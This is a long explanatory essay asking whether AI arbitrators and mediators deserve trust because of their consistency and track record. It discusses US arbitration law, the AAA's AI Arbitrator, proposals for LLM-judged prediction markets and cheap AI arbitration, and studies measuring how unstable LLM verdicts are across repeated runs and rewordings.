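# AI systems as arbitrators and mediators: whether consistency and past decisions justify trust

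## What arbitrators and mediators do, and the argument for using an AI

Arbitration and mediation are ways to settle a dispute without a trial. Firms use them when a contract breaks down, foreign investors use them against governments, and some online companies use them for customer complaints too small for a lawsuit. In both, a neutral third party works between the two sides. Until recently that third party was always a person, but AI systems now do some of the work. According to the American Arbitration Association's December 2025 article *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future*, the association has a system that drafts decisions in two-party construction disputes where the parties submit only documents, and a human arbitrator reviews and finalises each decision.

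An AI arbiter here means any AI system that decides a dispute or drafts the decision. People who favour using one tend to argue that a single model applied to every case will decide like cases alike, and that anyone can judge it by its past decisions. The strength of this argument depends partly on whose job the AI is taking over.

### Judges, arbitrators and mediators

A judge's power comes from the state, so a defendant who never agreed to come to court must still obey the judgment. The loser can usually appeal to a higher court on questions of law.

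An arbitrator's power comes from the parties. They sign a clause, often years before any dispute, promising to send their disputes to an arbitrator and obey the result. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds* (2010) that arbitration "is a matter of consent, not coercion". But a party that dislikes how the case is going cannot simply withdraw that consent. The arbitrator's written decision, called the award, binds both sides, and a court will enforce it much as it would a judgment.

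A mediator helps the two sides of a dispute talk and look for terms that both can accept, but doesn't decide the outcome. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on settlements reached through mediation, describes a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". If the parties settle, they are bound by their own agreement, and if they don't, they can take the dispute elsewhere.

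The argument from consistency and past decisions is mainly about arbitrators, because a poor arbitrator can make a party lose its case, while a poor mediator mostly wastes time or steers people towards a settlement they were free to refuse. A mediator can still favour one side when choosing which compromise to suggest, but makes no rulings that could be compared with each other.

### How little of an award a court will review

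In the United States the rules come from the Federal Arbitration Act. When the winner asks a court to confirm an award, the court must do so unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The U.S. Code's *Same; vacation; grounds; rehearing* (2024), which is section 10 of the Act, lists four grounds for setting an award aside:

- someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial;
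- an arbitrator's misconduct harmed a party's rights, for instance by a refusal to hear material evidence;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they produced no definite award.

A neighbouring section lets courts correct slips such as an evident miscalculation. An ordinary mistake of law is on neither list.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013) shows how much courts defer to arbitrators. John Sutter, a pediatrician, had a contract with a health insurer whose arbitration clause did not mention class actions. The arbitrator read the clause as allowing Sutter to bring claims on behalf of a whole class of doctors. The insurer challenged that decision in court, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. Justice Kagan wrote that even an arbitrator's "grave error" is not enough to overturn a decision, so long as the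 arbitrator was at least arguably interpreting the contract: "The potential for those mistakes is the price of agreeing to arbitration." Justices Alito and Thomas voted to uphold the decision even though they would have had little trouble finding the arbitrator's reading wrong if the question had been open to them.

Parties cannot agree to broader court review under the same statute. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and a tenant disputed who should pay to clean up contaminated land. They had agreed that the trial court should overturn any award that rested on an error of law. The arbitrator ruled for the tenant. The trial court found a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then ruled for the landlord. The outcome therefore depended on whether a court could review the award for legal error. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act's grounds are exclusive and that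 parties cannot add to them by agreement, though it left open other routes to broader review, such as enforcement under state law.

Trust matters more in arbitration than in court. A higher court may catch a judge's mistake, so a party can go to trial with some doubt about the judge. Arbitration usually lacks that safeguard, so a party has to settle any doubt about the arbitrator before signing the arbitration clause, or at the latest when the arbitrator is chosen.

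### How parties choose an arbitrator now

US law lets the parties decide how to choose their arbitrators, and courts follow the method in the contract. Large disputes commonly go to a panel of three, in which each side appoints one arbitrator and a third presides.

In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean write that selecting the tribunal takes a significant share of the effort and cost of a commercial case. Reputation, earlier awards and known leanings all affect who makes the shortlist. Parties put in this work, they explain, because two arbitrators given the same facts and law may well decide differently. All three work for or supervise Kleros, a dispute-resolution platform, so they have a business interest in the subject.

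Two awards from September 2001 come close to demonstrating this. Ronald Lauder, an American, had invested in a popular Czech television station. In 1999 the company that held the broadcasting licence ended its contract with Lauder's company, which destroyed the business, and Lauder blamed the Czech broadcasting regulator. He brought one arbitration in his own name under the US–Czech treaty. CME, a Dutch company he controlled, brought another under the Dutch–Czech treaty. IISD's *CME v. Czech Republic, Lauder v. Czech Republic* (2011) recounts that the tribunal in Lauder's own case refused all the relief he sought. Ten days later the other tribunal found for CME on every claim.

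The treaties explain only part of the difference. The Dutch one had unusually broad wording on the taking of investments, but the tribunals also disagreed about what happened. One accepted the regulator's conduct as an ordinary effort to enforce broadcasting law. The other concluded from the documents and witness statements that the regulator was pressing the station to give up its legal rights. A Swedish appeal court later upheld the CME award, so both results stood. Mondaq's *Swedish Court of Appeal Upholds Conflicting Award in Parallel BIT Arbitration Proceedings* links the court's narrow review to the international policy of enforcing awards wherever possible.

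### Noise and bias

This debate often uses two terms for error, noise and bias. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases. Bias is error that leans in one direction across many decisions. If ten arbitrators all overvalue the same claim by about the same amount, they share a bias. If their figures vary widely, some too high and some too low, they are noisy. Measuring bias requires some idea of the right answer, but measuring noise doesn't, because the variation is visible without it.

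Much of the vocabulary comes from *Noise*, a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* distinguishes variation between judges from variation within one judge, whose decisions may shift with mood or even the weather. The distinction matters for AI because giving every case to one decision-maker removes the variation between decision-makers but not the inconsistency in that decision-maker's own decisions.

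Noise can rarely be measured cleanly in real cases, because no two are quite the same. Even Lauder's two arbitrations fell under different treaties. The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that American judges ran on themselves, reported in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). Fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont received identical case files by post, five a week for six weeks, and wrote down the sentence they would give in each case. Twenty of the files came from real cases that probation officers had picked as ordinary, with names and dates altered.

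In an extortion case the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. In a bank robbery they ranged from five years to eighteen. In both cases at least six judges gave fifteen years or more and at least six others gave five years or less, so a few outliers do not account for the spread. In sixteen of the twenty cases the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. That disagreement remained in twelve cases even after setting aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each.

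The judges were not sentencing real defendants, so they may have taken less care. To address this objection, Partridge and Eldridge checked the eight cases of the most familiar kinds, using only judges with more than five years on the bench, and found much the same spread in sentences. They concluded that the experiment approximated what happened in court reasonably well. They also noted that parole would have narrowed the gap in time served, though it does not help a person who goes to prison when another judge would have given probation.

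Partridge and Eldridge found that hardly any of the judges were consistently harsh or lenient. Nearly all were more severe than their colleagues in some cases and milder in others, and the researchers could find no pattern that explained which. Sentencing is a different task from arbitration, so arbitrators may not behave this way. If they do, a candidate's general reputation for leaning one way is a weak guide to the next case, and even a party that has read all of the candidate's awards may be surprised by the decision.

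### The argument in five steps

Against this background an AI arbiter looks attractive. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. One model decides every dispute.
2. So it decides like cases alike.
3. People can check its past decisions.
4. The next dispute resembles the past ones.
5. So a good record justifies trust in the next decision.

Different people defend different parts of the argument. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, defends steps 1 and 2, arguing that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, defends step 3, arguing that people can make AI systems auditable in ways that human decision-makers are not. Steps 3 to 5 are implicit in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which imagines neutral AI adjudicators with a "well-deserved reputation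 for fairness" but concedes that the full version needs a neutrality nobody can achieve today. The political economist Andrew Hall comes closest to defending the whole argument in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, which proposes fixing one model and prompt in advance and building up a record on low-stakes contracts first.

Sunstein's claim may not apply to the AI arbiters that people now propose, because it is mostly about statistical formulas. Sunstein's main example, in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), is a program that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. It did better than human judges, which Sunstein attributes to its being less biased and "not at all noisy". Such a formula takes a fixed set of facts and returns the same score every time. The proposed arbiters are mostly large language models, systems trained on text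 that read a case file and write a reasoned answer. Being software doesn't guarantee that they are "not at all noisy" too, so this needs to be tested.

The five steps contain two separate claims. Steps 1 and 2 are about fairness, meaning that two people with the same case get the same result. Steps 3 to 5 are about trust, meaning whether someone about to sign an arbitration clause has good reason to expect a sound decision. Either claim can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both start from the idea of a single fixed model. A model that sides with the company whenever the evidence is doubtful treats all customers alike, but a customer who had studied its record would refuse to sign. Conversely, parties already trust human arbitrators on reputation and past awards alone, even though nobody has tested their consistency.

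The steps can also fail separately. The same model might give different answers to the same file on different days, in which case step 1 holds but step 2 fails. Step 3 can fail even when every past decision is public, because people can read a decision without being able to tell whether it was right. Bail decisions can be checked against later events, since some of the people released go on to commit crimes. A contract dispute usually offers no similar check, and court review doesn't provide one. Kagan wrote that upholding the award in Sutter's case did not imply agreement with it. When an award survives a challenge, the court has checked whether the arbitrator was honest and stayed within their authority, but not whether the decision was correct.

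Step 4 is the easiest to forget. A long record on unpaid construction invoices may be a poor guide to how the model will handle a quarrel between partners in a joint venture, and parties may start to write their claims differently once they learn what the model responds to. Someone could also accept the first four steps and still doubt the fifth, because a few hundred good decisions on small claims might be plenty for the next small claim but far too few for a contract on which a company's survival depends.

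Unlike the other steps, Step 1 is needed for both claims. If a provider replaces the model with a newer version under the same name, a claimant this year may get a different answer than a claimant with the same facts got last year, and the record the parties relied on when they signed will belong to a model that no longer decides their cases.

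## How AI arbitration and mediation systems work

The four main designs differ in how much the model decides and who can overrule it. The American Arbitration Association already offers one to paying parties. Two others, one for betting markets and one for everyday contracts, exist only as proposals. Google DeepMind tested the fourth, a mediation system, on volunteers in 2024.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

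The American Arbitration Association opened its drafting system, the AI Arbitrator, in November 2025. By December 2026, the association's *AI Arbitrator* page listed the system as available for commercial as well as construction disputes, still only in two-party, documents-only cases.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant starts a case by filing a short account of the dispute and the remedy sought, and paying $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and a contract that already called for the association's arbitration sends the case down the ordinary route. If it agrees, the case goes through these stages:

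1. The parties take turns to file statements, evidence and legal authority, with ten business days for each turn. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only what is in these filings.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and produces a timeline and a list of the main issues. The parties check the summaries and comment on them.
3. The human arbitrator reviews and edits the list of issues. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
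4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and who pays the costs.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it. After that the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. A builder can object if the AI has misdescribed an invoice, but cannot respond to the reasoning that led from the invoice to the result. The AI also picks, from the association's roster, the human arbitrator who will check its work. A party can object to that arbitrator on grounds such as bias, and the association will then have the AI appoint someone else.

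It is hard to tell from the association's own descriptions how much the human arbitrator decides. Its website says the AI does not decide cases on its own and acts mainly as a tool for analysis and summary, but parties who sign up under the rules consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". In the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, Diana Didia, the association's technology chief, distinguishes the AI Arbitrator from tools that only summarise documents. She says it carries out substantive legal analysis and proposes outcomes that human arbitrators must validate. Her description fits the procedure better, because an arbitrator who receives a reasoned draft that includes a sum of money is reviewing a decision that already exists.

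Critics worry that arbitrators will simply sign the drafts they receive. *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026), an opinion piece on the association's website, responds that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they will know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true for the first few dozen cases, but it's a weak safeguard once the service becomes routine. There is also financial pressure to review less carefully, since an arbitrator who reworks every draft from the beginning saves little time.

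The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build it. Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, quoting The Verge, reports that the system runs on OpenAI's models. Didia adds that the association restricts the models to a defined body of material and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant texts and gives them to the model as it writes.

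Step 1 of the argument, that one model decides every dispute, may not hold when a system uses another company's models, because those models can be upgraded. Didia acknowledges that such a system needs fresh validation after each upgrade. The rules in force on the day a case is filed govern it to its end, but they don't guarantee that the model will stay the same.

#### Size, cost and speed

The system handles only claims for money. It issues no binding awards in California, and parties elsewhere can choose a non-binding award. *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (National Law Review, May 2026) gave the limit for construction claims as $25,000 and named disputes between health insurers and the providers they pay as the next planned area. The $2,500 filing fee is a tenth of a $25,000 claim and half of a $5,000 claim, though the award can make the loser pay it.

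The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and results 20–25% sooner. These figures probably reflect little data from real cases. In October 2025, before the system opened, the association gave almost the same numbers in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* and attributed them to "early testing". The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association's current page lists the product's prizes but not how many cases it has decided.

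The association has also given a more ambitious estimate, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, that a case can take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. The deadlines in the rules don't guarantee this. If both sides use all the time they have, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries. A case can finish in under 45 calendar days only if the parties file early.

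#### The software around the model

The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 describe faults that have little to do with legal reasoning but could affect a result. Before that release, the software could work out an award from an unfinished analysis of the issues. The AI assistant could give an arbitrator the same answer about different documents. The filing form also selected a binding award by default, so a party could agree to one without deliberately choosing it.

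The association fixed these faults but listed others as still open. In some cases, the page summarising a dispute could wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement. Parties who notice this can contact the association, which will confirm that the arbitrator has the full file. Such bugs mean that two identical claims could reach the same model in different states. Bugs are normal in new software, and the human review may well catch most of them.

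### A judge fixed in advance for prediction markets

Andrew Hall's proposal, which a16z crypto published in January 2026, goes much further in keeping the decision-maker constant. It concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. A contract might pay $1 if a certain candidate wins an election. If it trades at 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance of a win at about 60%.

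Someone then has to decide whether the event happened, which can be hard. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, to be settled by the website of a federal personnel office. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the office updated its site on November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Another contract, with more than $200 million in bets, asked whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit to an event. It first resolved as "Yes", but the holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote on disputed contracts, objected, and the result became "No". Large holders of the token may have bets on the contracts they judge, which Hall regards as a serious conflict of interest.

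Under Hall's design, the person who creates a contract chooses the question, the exact version of the large language model that will answer it, and the exact prompt the model will receive. The creator records these choices on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders can inspect all of this, along with the information sources the model may use, before they put any money in. When the contract is due to be settled, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

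In the basic design, no one reviews the model's answer. People still decide which models to trust and what to do when a model is obviously wrong, but Hall wants them to do this by setting general rules instead of stepping in case by case. A platform that can set aside obviously wrong answers leaves traders guessing which answers it will reject, but some traders will lose money to a plain mistake if the platform has no such power.

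Hall accepts that models will misread articles, invent facts and sometimes apply the criteria inconsistently. He replies that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," because traders can allow for its known tendencies.

A predictable judge helps traders more than it helps members of the public who use market prices as forecasts. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, and traders know that the judge misses one in ten of the events that do happen, a contract that pays $1 when the judge rules that the event happened is worth 54 cents. Someone who buys at that price has no complaint about the judge, because the price already includes its errors. But anyone who reads the price as the chance of the event will underestimate it. Hall objects to present-day markets partly because their prices mix the odds of an event with guesses about how the resolution process will treat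 it. A predictable judge makes that treatment easier to estimate, but the price still depends on it.

The claim is harder to apply to arbitration. Suppose an AI arbiter always rejects a builder's claim for extra work unless the customer signed for the change. A large building firm will learn this quickly and collect the signatures, while a small builder on a first big job may learn it by losing a claim. If both sides knew how the arbiter rules, they could adjust the price or refuse to sign, as a trader can, but often only one side will know. Hall advises technology companies and blockchain projects, and his publisher, a16z, invests in them, so both have some interest in these markets growing.

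### Forethought's sketch of cheap arbitration

The research organisation Forethought argues that many useful deals never happen because enforcing them through arbitration would cost too much. In a 2026 sketch, it imagines an AI service that people could add to any contract with a standard clause.

Before any dispute arose, the service would read the contract, pick out the key terms and ask both parties to confirm that it had understood the terms correctly. It might also flag a vague clause, or point the parties to a public database of earlier decisions so that they could see how a dispute would probably end.

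If a dispute arose, the system would collect messages, transaction logs and other records from the platforms the parties use. It would interview each side and let them add evidence. It would assess the case from several viewpoints, such as legal precedent, common-sense morality and each party's own position, and simulate a debate where they conflict. Finally, it would judge what is fairest overall and explain why. Some versions would also automatically release money held in escrow. If the system found evidence that was very likely fraudulent, it would add a small penalty.

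"Fairest" is a looser standard than most arbitration clauses set. A system that weighs common-sense morality against the contract's wording might not pass even the lenient test the Supreme Court applied in Sutter's case. The parties could agree to the looser standard when they sign, but then they would need to know much more about how the system decides what is fair.

A dissatisfied party could pay a small fee to submit more evidence and have an automated system review the case in more depth. A larger fee would bring in human auditors, and as a last resort the party could go to court. Separately, auditors would check a sample of decisions to keep the system reliable. The fees discourage hopeless appeals, but they also mean that a wrong decision in a $50 dispute will usually stand, since few people would pay for a human to review it.

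Forethought concedes that more than neutrality is missing. In its view, language models can already do basic versions of the reading, evidence-gathering, weighing and explaining, but may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases. They cannot handle conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world. This is a serious gap because many disputes depend on such facts, like whether the plumber came on Tuesday or whether the wall was already cracked.

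For these reasons, Forethought would begin with low-stakes disputes and purely online ones, where the records are easier to trust. It also suggests a parallel trial, in which an AI system receives the full file of a real arbitration and reaches its own conclusion, but only the human arbitrator's decision counts. An arbitration firm could run such a trial on its current caseload.

### Mediation and the Habermas Machine

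In mediation, the model makes proposals and the parties decide whether to accept them. The best-known experimental system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about reaching agreement through free and equal discussion.

In one study, researchers put people in Britain into small groups and gave each group a political question, on subjects such as immigration or the minimum wage. Each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model read the opinions and drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to simulate an election between the drafts. The members saw the leading drafts, ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner. The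 language model then wrote revised statements, and the group chose again.

More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. When Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators who worked from the same opinions and criticisms, participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Members' views tended to move closer together after the discussion.

The lead is modest, since an even split would be 50%. The human mediators were also participants given the role for the study, and professionals might have done better. But the system ran on a version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and current models write far better. The task is a larger limitation, because the groups were looking for a statement they could all endorse, and nobody stood to lose money or a home if they failed. A mediator between a landlord and a tenant has to find terms that both will live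 with, which is a different skill from drafting a statement that both will approve.

Forethought cites the Habermas Machine as evidence that quick AI facilitation is already fairly feasible, and Chord as an existing service of this kind. In the design Forethought sketches, an AI system interviews 3 to 300 people privately, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes next steps until enough of them are satisfied.

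Forethought's sketch for bargaining is more ambitious. Each side would have its own AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator would receive both sides' secrets without passing them on. Suppose a seller would accept $80,000 and a buyer would pay up to $90,000. A mediator with both figures could propose $85,000 at once. But the seller might claim a minimum of $88,000 to get a better price, and a seller who claims $95,000 loses the deal. Forethought concedes that, by known impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator unless the parties give up many good deals. Better AI won't remove that problem, though a good design might make lying rarely worthwhile. Forethought also judges that the security such a mediator would need in high-stakes talks can't yet be achieved.

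In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association announced a simpler tool, the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's logic to one party's papers and returns a non-binding decision. The National Law Review suggests that lawyers could use it to prepare for settlement talks. It may make an overconfident client more realistic, but its decision is based on only one side's papers, so two opponents who each use it could both expect to win.

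### What record each design would leave

The most useful record of the AI Arbitrator would pair each AI draft with the award the human arbitrator signed. If arbitrators changed the outcome in one case out of five, parties would learn something about both the AI and the human review. The association holds this material but keeps its cases confidential, and the rules bar parties from calling the arbitrator to testify in court. Unless the association publishes totals, people outside it can judge only from their own cases. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke predicts in *The AI Arbitrator* that companies with many similar disputes may track time, fees, the quality of awards and later challenges. This could give a large contractor a useful private record that a homeowner with one dispute couldn't build.

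Hall's markets would leave a much more open record, with the question, model version, prompt and answer available for every contract. But Hall notes that trading will scatter if each market creator picks a different model and prompt, and the evidence would scatter too, with a few dozen decisions for each combination. He suggests that the industry test models on low-stakes contracts and gradually settle on standard combinations.

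Forethought's service would produce published reasons, audit results and appeals. The audits would be more informative than the appeals if auditors chose cases at random, because people appeal only when they have lost and think an appeal is worth the fee. In Forethought's parallel trial, a human and an AI would each decide the same cases. Comparing their decisions would show how often they disagree but not which was right, as with the two tribunals in Lauder's dispute.

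An AI mediator's record would consist of proposals, ratings and a settlement rate. This record is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a mediator can reach a high settlement rate either by finding good compromises or by wearing down the side less able to continue.

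## Whether the same AI decides the same dispute the same way

People usually expect software to be consistent. As an article in the National Law Review puts it, for identical inputs, "an algorithm should deliver identical outputs". Its author gave legal tasks to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found this assumption unreliable.

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument assume that the same AI decides the same dispute the same way. A model's decision can change even when it receives the same file twice. The decision can also change when two claimants describe the same facts in different words, or when the provider replaces the model with a newer version.

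### Why a model can give two answers to one file

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same case file should always produce the same text.

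In practice, the same AI often decides the same dispute differently on different runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A machine that kept only three would add 1,230 and 23.4 and get 1,250, losing the last 3.4. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

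A model does an enormous number of such sums for every token. To save time, the provider's servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. So the numbers behind a claimant's decision can depend on how many other customers were using the service at that moment. The differences are tiny and rarely matter. But when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

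### Repeated runs on hard legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether a model picks the same winner each time it is asked about the same case. They used 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's model o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that models would not recognise the case. The researchers then asked each of three models 20 times, at temperature 0, which party should win.

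Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 53 of the 500 questions (10.6%). GPT-4o did so on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4%). The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, although its temperature cannot be lowered, and it changed its answer on 14.

These percentages overstate how often a second hearing would change the result, because a question counted as unstable if even one run out of 20 gave a different answer. Two runs picked at random would differ 10% of the time with a 19–1 split and 53% of the time with a 10–10 split. Even if every unstable question had split evenly, two runs of Claude 3.5 would have differed on fewer than 6% of the 500 questions, and two runs of Gemini 1.5 on about 27%. The questions were also unusually hard, since experienced judges had disagreed about all of them. A model's answers should vary much less in a simple dispute, such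 as one over an unpaid invoice.

A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. On one question, the models differed from run to run on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, which would make it unlawful.

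This is a problem for a design like the American Arbitration Association's, in which a human arbitrator reviews one AI draft. Another run might contradict even a well-reasoned draft, and the arbitrator could not tell this from the draft itself. The risky cases are also hard to identify by subject or difficulty. Only 24 questions produced unstable answers from all three models, and questions that were unstable for one model were only slightly more likely to be unstable for another.

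### Repeated runs on newer models

Companies have since replaced all of these models. The closest tests on current ones ask a model to choose the better of two answers to a question, which is simpler than deciding a lawsuit but also has two sides and one winner. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each of 972 such comparisons twice to five models from 2026 and two older ones. Some comparisons involved open-ended questions, such as requests for advice or role play, and others involved mathematics and science questions with a definite answer.

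| Model | Same verdict twice, open-ended questions | Same verdict twice, questions with a definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.4% | 98.5% |

Current models are therefore fairly repeatable, but on the open-ended questions two of the five were less repeatable than GPT-4o. Newer models are much better in other ways, and the order of the answers now hardly affects them, but they are not clearly more repeatable. Three of the seven models no longer let the user set the temperature, so an arbitration provider could not choose the most deterministic setting for them.

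All five of the newer models were more consistent on questions with a definite answer. Something similar is probably true of disputes, so an AI arbiter would be more consistent in deciding whether a notice arrived within 30 days than whether a delay was reasonable.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026), who works at Google, ran four models ten times on thousands of comparisons, with the version fixed and the temperature at 0. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on about 5% of the comparisons. Nearly seven in eight comparisons got the same verdict in all ten runs. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so their outcomes were not far from a coin toss.

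Repeatability also varied widely between models. On the same set of comparisons, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 0.13% of the time and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 5%. High repeatability doesn't seem to carry over to a model's successors. Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable in Ayyagari's test, while Haiku 5.5 was the least repeatable of the current models on Lukassen and colleagues' open-ended questions. The two studies used different settings and questions, which may explain part of the gap between the two Haiku models.

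Overall results barely changed from run to run. Ayyagari used the comparisons to rank ten other models, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, the top five were the same in every run. Similarly, an arbitration provider that checks its system by counting successful claims could get almost the same number each time, even though a few claimants in close cases won or lost depending on the run.

A test on real court documents found more variation. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that reads court judgments and lists the legal issues in each, along with the laws and cases cited. Two identical runs at temperature 0 produced lists of issues that overlapped by 78% (identical lists would score 100%). For the issues that both runs found, the legal references overlapped by 73%. Some of those references were fabricated, and a later filter removes them. The two runs matched each other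 about as closely as the model's output matched that of human experts, so part of the variation may arise because the task has no single right answer.

The American Arbitration Association's draft awards are based on such a list, so they could repeat an omission of this kind unless the parties or the arbitrator notice it first.

#### Taking a majority of several runs

Running a model is cheap, so a provider could run each dispute several times and take the majority decision. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, estimated how many runs this would take. Two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, at the default temperature. On average, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

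Taking the majority of 11 runs works well for cases that are already fairly clear. If 90% of all possible runs would favour the claimant, the majority will almost certainly favour the claimant too. If only 60% would, the claimant still loses a quarter of the time. Voting helps least in the closest cases, but the count would still be useful, because the parties could see from a 6–5 result how near they came to the opposite outcome.

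### Wording and format

Sending the same file twice is a narrow test of step 2, because no two claimants write the same file. A consistent arbiter should also give the same answer when the facts and the law are the same but the wording differs.

US judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what "landscaping" ordinarily means in a case about whether an insurance policy for landscaping covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether the answer to such a question depends on how the judge asks it. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, each phrased nine ways. Some phrasings only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes". Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement that the customer was covered.

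Models gave the same judgment across all nine phrasings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This is less damning than it sounds, partly because one phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which would confuse many people. Several models were also very small. Three gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, and a model that always answers "yes" contradicts itself when the question is reversed.

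GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same judgment across all nine phrasings on only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but across at least seven phrasings on 125. The researchers read each judgment from the first word of the answer, so the models had no chance to reason first. Current models would probably do better, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to them.

More recent models still have the weakness to some degree. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, that judged material against a written policy. When the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, some verdicts changed. Few of the affected items were the same for any two models. Contracts raise the same difficulty, since two companies may write the same obligation in different words.

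Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs doesn't remove the effect of wording. Yagubyan compared two equivalent instructions, running each 20 times per question, and the majority verdict differed between them in a quarter of the cases. The test covered only ten questions and two older models, so the rate is rough. But repeated runs with one wording can only average out random variation, not any bias the wording itself produces.

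Lukassen and colleagues tested some new models that write no text and only return a probability for each permitted answer. One of these, Clef Flash, repeated all its verdicts when it received the same comparisons again. But 9% of its verdicts changed when the researchers put the same text into a different layout, with a separate field for the question and each answer. A claimant could therefore lose because of how the filing form arranged the evidence, even if the provider truthfully advertised that the system gives the same answer every time.

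#### Scores that contradict choices

The result can also depend on the kind of answer the arbiter must give. Ordinary arbitrators can award any sum the evidence supports. In final-offer arbitration, which baseball uses for salary disputes, each side names a figure and the arbitrator must pick one. An arbiter with settled views should give compatible answers under both procedures.

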